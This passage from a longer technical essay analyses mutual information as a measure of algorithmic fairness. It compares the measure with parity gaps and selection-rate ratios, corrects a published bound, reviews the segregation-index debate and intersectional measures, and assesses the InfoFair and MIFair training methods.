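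Mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so small disparities give very small values. For two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate of one half, a gap of 20 percentage points gives 0.029 bits, 10 points gives 0.0072 and 2 points gives 0.0003. Reducing the gap from 20 points to 10 therefore looks like a bigger improvement on a chart of mutual information than on a chart of the gap.

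Mutual information also depends on the group shares and the overall selection rate. The factor π(1−π) is 0.25 when the groups are the same size but 0.0099 when one group makes up 1% of the population, so the same gap gives about 1/25 as much information. The denominator contains p̄(1−p̄), which is 0.25 when the firm hires half of all applicants and 0.0475 when it hires 5%. The same gap therefore gives about five times as much information at the 5% rate, because a difference of a few percentage points is large when so few applicants are hired.

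The approximation is less accurate when the gap is large compared with the overall selection rate. For two groups of equal size with selection rates of 15% and 1%, it gives 0.048 bits, while the exact figure is 0.057.

### Where the rankings differ

The table applies the exact formula to five firms. Where the groups differ in size, the smaller one has the lower selection rate.

| Group shares | Selection rates | Parity gap, points | Selection-rate ratio | I(A;Ŷ), bits | I(A;Ŷ)/H(A) |
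|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.67 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 90% and 10% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.67 | 0.0105 | 0.022 |
| 99% and 1% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 0.67 | 0.0012 | 0.014 |
| 50% and 50% | 15% and 1% | 14 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% and 0% | 50 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.12 |

The top three firms all treat members of a given group the same way, yet the mutual information falls by a factor of 25 as the disadvantaged group shrinks from half of the applicants to 1%. Dividing by H(A) removes much of this dependence on group size, but the normalised value still halves.

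The firm in the last row never hires anyone from a group that makes up 1% of its applicants. It is the worst of the five by gap, ratio and normalised information, but the second best by raw mutual information, slightly ahead of the firm that hires 40% of a 10% minority. Dividing by H(A) cannot reorder models tested on the same people, but it changes the ranking here because the firms have different applicants.

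The parity gap and mutual information can also rank two pairs of hiring rates differently when the population stays the same. With groups of equal size, rates of 60% and 40% have the larger gap, but rates of 15% and 1% have about twice the mutual information. At 15% and 1%, 94% of the people hired belong to the favoured group, so knowing that someone was hired is nearly enough to identify their group. The ratio of the rates agrees with mutual information in this case, but not when 60% and 40% are compared with 10% and 2%. The latter pair has a much worse ratio (0.2 against 0.67) but less mutual information (0.022 bits against 0.029).

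Swapping hires and rejections leaves mutual information unchanged but can greatly change the ratio of selection rates. Suppose one firm hires 15% of one group and 1% of the other, and a second firm hires 99% and 85%. Both have a gap of 14 points and, if the groups are the same size, mutual information of 0.057 bits. The ratio is 0.07 at the first firm and 0.86 at the second, so only the second passes the four-fifths test. Someone concerned with rejections could still object that the second firm rejects 15% of one group and only 1% of the other. Mutual information gives equal weight to disparities in hiring and rejection, while the selection-rate ratio depends only on hiring rates.

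### The missing sign

As the hiring example showed, swapping the selection rates of two equal-sized groups leaves the mutual information unchanged. When the groups differ in size, swapping the rates can change it, but the change doesn't indicate which group is disadvantaged.

Suppose a firm hires applicants from one group at a rate of 15% and from another at 1%, a parity gap of 14 points, and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants. The mutual information is 0.017 bits if the minority has the 1% rate and 0.030 bits if it has the 15% rate. It differs because the firm hires 13.6% of all applicants in the first case and only 2.4% in the second, and a given gap carries more information when hiring is rare.

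An engineer choosing between these two models by mutual information, whether or not it is divided by H(A), would pick the one that disadvantages the minority. The signed difference in selection rates (the minority's minus the majority's) distinguishes the models, because it is −14 points for that model and +14 for the other.

### From a limit on information to a limit on the gap

The lower bound makes it possible to control the gap by limiting mutual information. Rearranged, it is

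Δ ≤ √( I(A;Ŷ) / [2π(1−π)] ),

with the information in nats. Some researchers treat such a limit as a fairness criterion in its own right. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025), for example, defines bounded statistical parity as mutual information of at most ε.

The parity gap that a given ε permits depends heavily on the group shares. Setting ε to 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats) limits the gap to about 12 points for even groups, about 20 points when one group makes up 10% of the population, and 59 points when it makes up 1%. The last figure is slightly too high because Pinsker's inequality is loose for large differences. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) gives an explicit formula for the best possible version of the inequality, and an exact calculation for the 1% group puts the largest gap at about 57 points. A firm could hire 68% of the majority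 and 12% of this 1% minority with a mutual information of 0.0097 bits, which is still below ε.

It is therefore safer to choose the largest acceptable gap first and then calculate the limit on mutual information that guarantees it. For a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the limit is 0.0018 bits if the two groups are the same size, or 0.00007 bits if one group makes up 1% of the total. Limits this small are hard to check without a great deal of data.

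### Gupta and colleagues' theorem

An organisation that shares data may not know what decisions others will base on them. It can release a representation, a transformed version of each person's data, for others to use in place of the original. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that limiting the information about A in the representation limits the parity gap of every decision based on it, and uses this result to develop a training method.

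Let Z be the representation. Their Theorem 2 is that, for two groups and any decision rule that acts on Z,

I(A;Z) ≥ g(π, Δ),

where Δ is the parity gap of the resulting decisions, and g is a non-negative, convex function that strictly increases with Δ. If the organisation keeps I(A;Z) below some level, then g must be below that level too, and this caps Δ. The cap holds even for a decision-maker who sets out to treat the groups as differently as possible, provided that Z is the only source of information about A.

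Earlier researchers had already used I(A;Z) as a stand-in for the parity gap, and often justified this by the data processing inequality. As Gupta and colleagues point out, that inequality is not enough. It guarantees that

I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;Z),

but the parity gap does not appear in it. If Z carries 0.01 bits, the decisions carry at most 0.01 bits, and the firm that never hires from a 1% group satisfies that condition with a gap of 50 points. To get from information to a gap, one needs a second inequality that takes account of the group shares. Pinsker's inequality provides it:

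2π(1−π)Δ² ≤ I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;Z).

Gupta and colleagues' own proof goes through the distributions of Z in the two groups. The selection rate in a group is the average, over that group's representations, of the probability that the rule selects someone with representation z. The gap is therefore

Δ = | ∫ P(Ŷ=1|z) [p(z|A=1) − p(z|A=0)] dz |.

They replace the difference in square brackets with its absolute value and the selection probability with 1. This leaves V, the full L1 distance between the two distributions, so Δ ≤ V. Next they write I(A;Z) as the weighted average of each group's divergence from the overall distribution of Z. The L1 distance from the overall distribution is (1−π)V for the group with share π and πV for the other. A refinement of Pinsker's inequality, which they take from a 1975 paper by Toussaint, bounds each divergence from below by an increasing function f of the distance.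 Putting Δ in place of V then gives

g(π, Δ) = (1−π) f(πΔ) + π f((1−π)Δ).

The theorem is correct, but its proof uses Δ ≤ V when the tighter bound Δ ≤ V/2 always holds. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total amount by which group 1's probabilities exceed the other group's equals the total amount by which they fall short, and each total is V/2. The gap is largest when a rule selects everyone whose representation is more common in group 1 and nobody else, and that gap is exactly V/2. The difference between the bounds is clearest when the groups have no representations in common. V is then 2, so the inequality in the proof allows a gap of up to 200 percentage points, twice the largest possible gap.

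Replacing V with V/2 changes g(π, Δ) to g(π, 2Δ). For small gaps, this quadruples the lower bound and halves the permitted gap. Under a budget of 0.01 bits, the published theorem limits the gap between groups of equal size to about 24 percentage points, but the correct limit is 12. When one group makes up 1% of the population, the published version excludes no gap, because its lower bound for a gap of 100 points is only 0.0076 bits, which is within the budget. The corrected version limits the gap to about 57 points.

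Later work has kept the original form. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the theorem to certify representations for every later use, and notes that it bounds an increasing function of the gap rather than the gap itself. A user has to invert that function numerically to find the largest permitted gap. The simpler bound, 2π(1−π)Δ², needs only a square root and is tighter than the published one, at least for small gaps.

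In their conclusion, Gupta and colleagues describe the result as "a one-to-one relationship" between information and parity, but they proved less than that. With groups of equal size and a 20-point parity gap, the decisions can carry between 0.029 and 0.108 bits of information about group membership. The representation Z can carry far more if the decision rule doesn't use the extra information. Low information in Z therefore guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when Z carries a lot of information.

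### The debate over group shares

Economists and sociologists who study segregation have long asked whether a measure of disparity should depend on the sizes of the groups. They work with the same kind of table, but with schools, neighbourhoods or occupations in place of decisions. In 1971, Theil and Finizza proposed an index equal to the mutual information between a pupil's race and school, now called the mutual information index. Dividing it by the entropy of the racial mix, H(A), gives the entropy index.

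Frankel and Volij (2011), in *Measuring school segregation*, gave the raw mutual information index a theoretical foundation. They listed properties that an ordering of school districts by segregation should have, and characterised the index by such properties for the class of all districts. In their *Measuring Segregation*, the entropy index violates two of the required properties. These results support the raw index only as far as one accepts the properties, and the index lacks the property that is in dispute.

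That property is composition invariance, which means that an index stays the same when the size of one group is multiplied by the same constant in every school. The parity gap is composition invariant because it depends only on the selection rates. Mutual information is not composition invariant, as the top three rows of the table show.

Mora and Ruiz-Castillo (2008), in *Isolating Changes in Net Residential Segregation from the Effect of Demographic Factors*, describe the arguments for and against making a segregation measure invariant to group sizes. Supporters of invariance hold that segregation has not changed if each race is spread over neighbourhoods in the same proportions as before, even if its size has changed. The idea comes from research on women's employment. If many more women take jobs, but men and women are spread over occupations in the same proportions as before, it seems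 odd to report a change in segregation. Opponents hold that a group's contribution should depend on its size, so that a country becomes more segregated when its most segregated groups grow.

Mora and Ruiz-Castillo defend the raw mutual information index in *Entropy-Based Segregation Indices* (2010) with an example about contact between races. Two cities each have two schools, and each school has pupils of only one race. One city has 50 pupils of each race, and the other has 99 of one and 1 of the other. The entropy index is 1 in both cities, while the mutual information is 0.69 nats in the even city and 0.06 in the uneven one. If each city merges its schools, every pupil in the even city moves from a completely segregated school to a completely integrated one, while 99 of the 100 pupils in the uneven city gain only one schoolmate of another race. Mutual information reflects this difference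 by falling much more in the even city, whereas the entropy index falls from 1 to 0 in both.

The choice of index can determine whether segregation appears to have risen or fallen nationally. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo studied public schools in American urban areas, where the share of minority pupils rose from 34.8% in 1989 to 48.1% in 2005. Over the same period, the mutual information index rose from 0.439 to 0.489 nats, while the entropy index fell from 0.434 to 0.411. The indexes moved in opposite directions mainly because the racial mix had become more diverse.

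Mora and Ruiz-Castillo keep the raw index and separate out the part of any change that comes from group and school sizes. They offer two ways to do this. Segregation net of these effects fell by 0.011 nats under one method and by 0.122 nats under the other. Elbers (2021), in *A Method for Studying Differences in Segregation Across Time and Space*, objects that the two methods can contradict each other. In a small example with three occupations, one attributes none of the change to the underlying pattern of segregation, while the other attributes a decrease of 0.021 to it.

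Elbers argues that dependence on group and occupation sizes is desirable when describing one place at one time, because the index then measures what the average person experiences. This dependence is a problem when comparing places or periods, so Elbers uses mutual information for description and a different decomposition, based on odds ratios, for comparison. An odds ratio does not change when a whole row or column of the table doubles. In the hiring example, the odds of getting the job are 60 to 40 in group 1 and 40 to 60 in group 2, so the odds ratio is 2.25 whatever the groups' sizes.

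The sociologists Charles and Grusky built their index entirely from odds ratios. But it counts every occupation equally, however few people work in it, and merging two equally segregated occupations can change the result. Elbers concludes that the dispute between the two kinds of index cannot be resolved, because they are designed for incompatible goals.

The invariant measures may not be invariant in practice. In *When All Measures Fail the Same Way*, Barron, Hall and colleagues used simulations and American census data to show that all the widely used indices of evenness vary strongly with group composition. One of these is the dissimilarity index, which reduces to the parity gap when there are only two outcomes. Algebraic invariance holds only if a group's rates stay the same as it grows, which is often impossible. For example, a firm with a fixed number of posts cannot keep hiring the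 same percentage of every group if applications from one group double.

For fairness, the dispute matters little when comparing two models on the same applicants, because the group shares are the same for both. It matters when a regulator compares employers or sets one limit for all of them. The argument from contact between races does not carry over well here. Contact depends on the numbers in both groups, but an applicant who has no chance of a job because of group membership is no better off if the group is small.

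The firm that never hires from a 1% group has lower mutual information than the firm with even groups and hiring rates of 60% and 40%. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the total number of people affected. Among 1,000 applicants, the first firm hires about five fewer members of the small group than it would at its overall rate, while the second hires 50 fewer from group 2. The lower value is misleading, however, if the aim is to find out whether any group receives very unequal treatment.

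The averaging causes the problem, so one remedy is to report each group's divergence from the overall selection pattern before weighting it by group share. This divergence is 0.99 bits for the excluded 1%, compared with 0.029 bits for each group in the hiring example. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo warn against reading such figures as separate contributions, since the overall pattern depends on every group. A group's divergence can therefore change when the firm treats another group differently.

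## Several groups, several attributes and several outcomes

For a yes-or-no decision, two groups have one parity gap, five groups have ten, and k groups have k(k − 1)/2. Summarizing these gaps in one number requires a rule for which groups to compare and how to combine the results. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call such a rule a meta-metric. Most of the rules they found in earlier papers use the largest deviation from the average, the mean deviation, or a comparison of the highest and lowest values.

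The largest gap between groups depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so it ignores how the other groups are treated. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) presents four patterns of unequal treatment for four groups, all with the same largest gap because the lowest rate is always 10% and the highest 90%. Here are four patterns of this kind, with groups of equal size.

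| Pattern | Selection rates | Largest gap, points | Average gap over all pairs, points | I(A;Ŷ), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group apart | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 80 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Two blocks | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 80 | 53 | 0.53 |
| Even steps | 90%, 63%, 37%, 10% | 80 | 44 | 0.29 |
| Two in the middle | 90%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 80 | 40 | 0.27 |

Mutual information requires no choice of pairs, because its formula already sums over every group. But a rule for combining the groups is built into it. For small differences, the earlier approximation extends to any number of groups:

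I(A;Ŷ) ≈ Σ π_a (p_a − p̄)² / [2p̄(1−p̄)] nats,

where p_a is the selection rate of group a and p̄ is the overall rate. This is an average of squared deviations, weighted by group share. *Fair Enough* (2023) arranges summaries by an exponent, which is 1 for the ordinary mean, 2 for the quadratic mean and infinity for the maximum. Mutual information is close to the quadratic mean, so large deviations count for more than they do in a plain average. That is why it rates "one group apart" as worse than "even steps", while the average gap ranks them the other way round.

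The choice of summary also affects which real model looks fairest. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on the Adult census data, with ten groups defined by sex and race, and compared how often each model correctly identified high earners in each group. A support vector classifier was the fairest by both mutual information and the largest gap, but the most biased by the share of pairs of groups whose gap exceeded a threshold. Each of the seven models was the fairest under at least one summary.

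The parity gap also needs a favourable class. Suppose a firm has three possible outcomes for applicants from two equal groups.

| | Hired | Waiting list | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The gap is zero if only a job counts as favourable, but 50 points if a place on the waiting list counts too. Mutual information uses all three columns and is 0.29 bits whichever outcomes people prefer. The drawback is that it would still be 0.29 bits if the last two columns were jobs at two equally good branches of the firm, where the difference might not matter to anyone.

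### The worst pair and the average

Averaging can hide a badly treated group even when that group is no smaller than the others, and the problem grows with the number of groups. Suppose all groups are the same size and a firm hires half of every group except one, from which it hires nobody. The largest gap between hiring rates is 50 percentage points however many groups there are, but the mutual information falls from 0.311 bits with two groups to 0.114 with eight, as three yes-or-no attributes would produce, and 0.031 with 32.

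Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed a measure called differential fairness, which depends on the worst pair of groups. It is the smallest ε for which, for every outcome y and every pair of groups a and a′,

|ln [P(y|a)/P(y|a′)]| ≤ ε.

In the original hiring example, with rates of 60% and 40%, ε is ln 1.5, or 0.41. When a firm hires nobody from one group, ε is infinite, however small the group.

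A limit on ε also limits mutual information. The overall probability of an outcome is an average of the groups' probabilities, so no group's probability can be more than e^ε times the overall probability. Every logarithm in the formula for mutual information is then at most ε. Mutual information is the average of these logarithms, so it is at most ε nats. The reverse does not hold, since mutual information can be close to zero while ε is infinite.

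Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that measures weighted by group size allow very high unfairness towards tiny groups. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write that some existing measures "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups. They propose testing instead whether every group probably receives some minimum level of performance.

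Other overall measures can also miss how large the difference is for the worst-affected subgroup. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compared data from two pairs of American states. Several standard distances between distributions were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both pairs, but the difference for the worst-affected subgroup was about 0.7 in one pair and 0.3 in the other.

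A guarantee for every group can also be too strict. Molina and Loiseau ask whether a company should give up accuracy to protect combinations of attributes that almost none of its clients will have. Their compromise allows the log ratio to exceed ε in a fraction δ of comparisons. For each comparison, they draw a prediction at random and then draw two groups in proportion to their shares of the people who received that prediction.

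A simpler option is to report both a measure of overall disparity and a worst-case measure. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, using differential fairness for the worst case. Mutual information could serve as the overall measure. Estimates for the pair of groups with the largest disparity still become unreliable when many groups are small.

### Two attributes together

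Intersectional fairness concerns groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Black women, as well as each sex and each race. Mutual information can be applied to these combined groups if the attributes are combined into a single variable, (A₁,A₂), with one value for each combination.

A model can satisfy parity for each attribute and still treat combinations of attributes very differently. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *InfoFair*, illustrate this with job offers and two imaginary races, orange and green. In an extreme version, 400 people apply, 100 from each combination of gender and race. Let A₁ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let A₂ be 1 for orange applicants and 0 for green ones. The firm hires everyone for whom exactly one of A₁ and A₂ is 1, which means all the green women and orange men, and no one else.

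| | Green (A₂ = 0) | Orange (A₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Men (A₁ = 0) | 0 of 100 hired | 100 of 100 hired |
| Women (A₁ = 1) | 100 of 100 hired | 0 of 100 hired |

The firm hires half of the men, half of the women, half of the green applicants and half of the orange ones, so I(A₁;Ŷ) and I(A₂;Ŷ) are both zero. But sex and race together determine the decision, so I(A₁,A₂;Ŷ) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

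The exact cancellation depends on the make-up of the applicants. If three-quarters of each sex were green, the same rule would select 75% of women and 25% of men, and a check on sex alone would detect the disparity.

The chain rule shows where the information lies:

I(A₁,A₂;Ŷ) = I(A₁;Ŷ) + I(A₂;Ŷ|A₁).

This decomposition follows from writing each term as a reduction in uncertainty about the decision. Learning A₁ reduces the entropy from H(Ŷ) to H(Ŷ|A₁), and then learning A₂ reduces it to H(Ŷ|A₁,A₂). In the example, the first term is 0 because there is no disparity between the sexes, and the second is 1 because all of the information comes from differences between the races within each sex.

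Usually both terms are positive. Suppose a second firm has the same applicants and these selection rates:

| | Green | Orange | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Women | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Sex and race together give 0.168 bits of mutual information. Sex alone accounts for 0.091, and race within each sex adds 0.077. The second term is the average of 0.008 bits among men and 0.147 among women, so about 95% of it comes from racial differences in how the firm treats women. An auditor could not see this from the total alone.

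The split depends on the order of the attributes. Starting with race gives 0.046 bits for race and 0.122 bits for sex within each race, with the same total. Neither split is more correct than the other, so an auditor should not quote the first term as "the" contribution of an attribute.

Because both terms in the chain rule are at least zero, neither attribute alone can carry more information about the prediction than the pair. Kang and colleagues state the special case of statistical parity, that a model satisfying it for all the attributes jointly also satisfies it for any subset. An organisation that has trained such a model need not retrain it to satisfy parity for fewer of those attributes.

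Adding up the single-attribute values does not generally give the joint value. Molina and Loiseau derive the exact difference for any number of attributes:

Σ I(A_k;Ŷ) − I(A;Ŷ) = C(A) − C(A|Ŷ).

A stands for all the attributes together. C(A), the total correlation, is the sum of the attributes' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero when the attributes are independent. C(A|Ŷ) is the same quantity conditional on the prediction. When the attributes are independent, the mutual information values for the single attributes therefore add up to at most the joint value. In the second firm, they total 0.136 bits, and the joint value is 0.168. When attributes overlap heavily, the sum can exceed the joint value. If A₂ were a copy of A₁, for example, the sum would count the same disparity twice.

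The difference between the joint value and the sum does not necessarily measure specifically intersectional discrimination. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, distinguish intersectional discrimination, in which the attributes interact, from additive discrimination, in which each attribute has its own separate effect. They simulated loan decisions with each kind of bias. Four existing measures of disparity between subgroups rose with both kinds, so they did not indicate which was present.

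They did not test mutual information, but a single joint value has the same limitation. The difference between the joint value and the sum of the single-attribute values is more informative, but it can be nonzero even without an interaction. If four equal groups have rates of 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, each attribute lowers an applicant's rate by 20 points regardless of the other, so there is no interaction in Kanubala and Valera's sense. The single-attribute values still add up to 0.0581 bits, while the joint value is 0.0594 bits.

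### InfoFair

Kang and colleagues built a training method, InfoFair, on the joint measure. It combines all the sensitive attributes into one vector, A, and adds a penalty for mutual information to the usual training loss:

loss + α·I(A;Z),

where Z is the set of features that the network extracts from a person's data and α sets the strength of the penalty. The true distributions are unknown, so the method rewrites the mutual information using a decoder, a small network that predicts A from Z. If q(A|Z) is the probability the decoder gives to the person's actual attributes, then

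I(A;Z) = H(A) + E[log q(A|Z)] + E[log (p(Z,A) / (p(Z)q(A|Z)))],

where E denotes an average over people. The equation holds for any decoder, because q cancels out of the last two terms. H(A) is fixed by the data, so training can ignore it. The middle term is higher when the decoder predicts the attributes well, and the last term corrects for its errors.

To estimate the correction, InfoFair trains a logistic regression to distinguish real pairs of features and attributes from pairs in which the decoder supplied the attributes. This takes little compute but is crude, because the regression has separate terms for Z and A but none for their interaction. Without the correction, the method reduces to adversarial debiasing, an earlier technique that trains a model to make a predictor of the sensitive attribute fail.

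Kang and colleagues compared InfoFair with seven other methods on COMPAS criminal-justice records (6,172 people), the Adult dataset (45,222) and a Dutch census (60,420). Two of the other methods could handle only a single binary attribute. Unfairness was measured by the average parity gap over all pairs of groups and all predicted classes, not by mutual information. The table shows their results for two attributes at once. It gives accuracy as the micro F1 score, which equals accuracy when each person has one label.

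| Dataset and attributes | No fairness method: accuracy, average gap | InfoFair: accuracy, average gap | Best competing result: accuracy, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender and race | 97.2%, 23.4 points | 87.7%, 23.1 points | No useful improvement |
| Adult, gender and race | 83.0%, 8.3 points | 81.8%, 8.2 points | 82.4%, 7.5 points |
| Dutch census, gender and marital status | 83.2%, 17.2 points | 81.9%, 12.8 points | 82.6%, 12.5 points |

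InfoFair reduced the gap by about a quarter on the Dutch census data, but by less than 2% on COMPAS and Adult. On COMPAS it also lost 9.5 points of accuracy. It reduced the gap much more when gender was the only sensitive attribute, by 23% on COMPAS, 29% on Adult and 43% on the Dutch census.

Kang and colleagues conclude that InfoFair has the best balance of fairness and accuracy in most cases. This is hard to accept for two attributes, because on both Adult and the Dutch census a competing method was more accurate and had a smaller gap. However, the competing methods were erratic. GerryFair, which had the best result on the Dutch census, raised the gap on Adult from 8.3 points to 21.5. Two others eliminated the gap on every dataset by giving everyone the same prediction.

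The choice of measure may explain some of InfoFair's weak results. Its penalty gives more weight to larger groups, whereas the average gap counts every pair of groups equally. Kang and colleagues also used the same penalty strength, α = 0.1, for all three datasets, and a stronger penalty might have reduced the gaps further.

### MIFair

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other fairness criteria. It starts from the template I(A;B), where A again contains all the sensitive attributes and B is the "benefit", the variable that a given criterion requires to be independent of group membership.

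| Criterion | Benefit B | People included |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The prediction | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | The prediction | Those whose true outcome is favourable |
| Predictive equality | The prediction | Those whose true outcome is unfavourable |
| Overall accuracy equality | Whether the prediction is correct | Everyone |

For equalized odds, they add the values for equal opportunity and predictive equality, with a weight on each.

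MIFair adds the chosen measure to the training loss, multiplied by a strength η. To estimate it, the method takes a batch of training examples and replaces each probability in the formula with an average. The joint probability of group a and benefit b, for example, becomes

P̃(a,b) = (1/n) Σ 1[A_i = a]·p(B_i = b),

where n is the batch size, the bracket is 1 if person i belongs to group a and 0 otherwise, and the last factor is the model's own probability. This makes the penalty smooth enough to train on, and it avoids a second network such as InfoFair's decoder. But for statistical parity it has the same weakness as the 2012 prejudice index, because it depends only on each group's average score.

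The estimator also needs every subgroup to appear in each batch. A missing subgroup adds nothing to the sum, so that training step does not penalize the model for treating it unfairly. The smallest subgroup in the Adult experiments makes up about 2% of people, so a random batch of 64 would contain nobody from it about 27% of the time. Monnier and colleagues avoided the problem on Adult by using the entire training set of 33,916 people as one batch.

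Their Adult experiments combined race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, to form eight groups. They trained a small neural network separately for three of the criteria and averaged the results over five runs. For statistical parity, a penalty strength of about 0.16 was enough to bring every pair of groups within 20 percentage points of each other, while equal opportunity needed a strength of about 13. Only about a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes, which leaves few high-income examples from the smaller groups, and the results were weakest for non-white subgroups. Overall accuracy was within 20 points for every pair even without a penalty.

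Without a penalty, the mutual information for statistical parity was only 0.0037, even though at least one pair of groups differed by more than 20 points. A reader who saw only the mutual information would probably have thought the model was close to fair.

Monnier and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, with groups defined by sex and by whether the person is labelled chubby. The tasks were to recognise smiling and to classify hair as blond, brown or black, where no class is obviously favourable. At the strongest setting in the hair-colour task, mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

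Although the criteria share a template, Monnier and colleagues caution that their raw values are not, in general, directly comparable, and suggest dividing by H(B) when a comparison is needed. H(B), the upper limit on the raw value, is 0.29 bits for overall accuracy if a model is right 95% of the time, but 1 bit for statistical parity if it selects half of all people. They nevertheless compare the raw starting values on Adult (0.0037 for statistical parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for overall accuracy) and conclude that the model is less biased in its accuracy than in its selection rates. The shorter version of *MIFair* omits this comparison.

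The criteria are not interchangeable in training either. When Monnier and colleagues penalised only unequal accuracy, the gaps in selection rates barely shrank and the gaps in equal opportunity grew.

One test, on 20 groups defined by sex and race in the Adult data, compared MIFair with one earlier method that penalises differences in selection rates. The earlier method does this with kernel density estimation, which smooths data into a continuous distribution. The total deviation in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's selection rate and the overall rate.

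| Model | Accuracy | Total deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| MIFair, 90% of maximum strength | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Earlier method, 90% of maximum strength | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

Each method did better on the measure closer to its own penalty. MIFair was much more accurate, but 90% of maximum strength may not be equivalent for the two methods. That setting was clearly too high for the earlier method to be useful, since a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time.

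At half strength, the earlier method had an accuracy of 76.0%, a total deviation of only 0.021 and a reported mutual information of 0.32. If the last two figures describe the same decisions, the mutual information must be wrong. A total deviation of 0.021 means that no group's selection rate is more than 2.1 percentage points from the overall rate, and differences that small cannot produce such a high value.

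## Equalized odds and predictive parity in the same terms

Equalized odds and predictive parity also require independence from the group, but only once another variable is known, so conditional mutual information can measure how far a model departs from each. The equalized odds gap is

I(A;Ŷ|Y),

and the predictive parity gap exchanges the prediction and the true outcome:

I(A;Y|Ŷ),

which is what the true outcome reveals about the group to someone who already knows the prediction. Each is zero exactly when its criterion holds. The names are Hamman and Dutta's, while Hertweck and Räz call the same quantities the separation gap and the sufficiency gap.

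In the earlier version of the hiring example where each group had 250 suitable applicants, the equalized odds gap was 0.047 bits. Sorting the same people by decision instead of by suitability gives the predictive parity gap. Of those hired, 75% are suitable in group 1 (225 of 300) and 87.5% in group 2 (175 of 200). Of those rejected, 12.5% are suitable in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The mutual information between group and suitability is 0.018 bits among both the hired and the rejected, so the gap is 0.018 bits. Group 2 has the larger share of suitable applicants in both cases, which shows that it had to meet a higher standard.

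### An identity linking the gaps

The prediction and the outcome together carry I(A;Ŷ,Y) of information about the group. The chain rule splits this total in either order:

I(A;Ŷ,Y) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ)

I(A;Ŷ,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

The two right-hand sides must therefore be equal:

I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y).

In the hiring example, this is 0.029 + 0.018 = 0 + 0.047. The term I(A;Y) depends on the data, not the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is zero exactly when the groups have equal base rates. For a given dataset, any two of the other three terms determine the third.

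In the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones repay on time, so I(A;Y) is 0.043 bits. The table compares three of their operating points with a perfect model, with all information in bits. The last column shows how much information the prediction gives about repayment.

| Model | Selection rates, experienced and young | I(A;Ŷ) | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap | I(Ŷ;Y) |
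|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 43% and 34% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.095 |
| Equal selection rates | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.200 |
| Perfect prediction | 33% and 10% | 0.043 | 0 | 0 | 0.849 |

The model with equal error rates selects 70% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't in both groups. The model with equal selection rates also selects 70% of those who will repay, but it selects 10% of the experienced workers who won't and 26% of the young workers who won't. As a result, among those it selects, 78% of the experienced workers and 23% of the young workers repay their mortgages.

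### Why the criteria conflict

No model can satisfy both statistical parity and predictive parity when base rates differ between groups. If both criteria hold, the left side of the identity is zero, so I(A;Y) must also be zero, which means the base rates are equal.

Statistical parity and equalized odds can hold together, as random selection shows, but for a yes-or-no outcome they do so only in a useless model. Suppose a model selects a fraction t of the people with a favourable outcome and a fraction f of the others, and that these fractions are the same in both groups. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of bt + (1−b)f, so the selection rates differ by

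(b₁ − b₂)(t − f).

With unequal base rates, this is zero only if t = f, meaning the model selects people without regard to their outcomes. Bargh and colleagues show the same result on a chart with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical. The points at which a model selects 30% of a group form a straight line, with slope −2 for experienced workers and −9 for young ones. The lines cross only where t and f are both 30%.

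Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on parity, partly out of concern about Dutch practice. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing profiling that includes a check of whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, which is equivalent to statistical parity. The mortgage model with equal selection rates would pass this check despite its unequal error rates, and the one with equal error rates would fail it.

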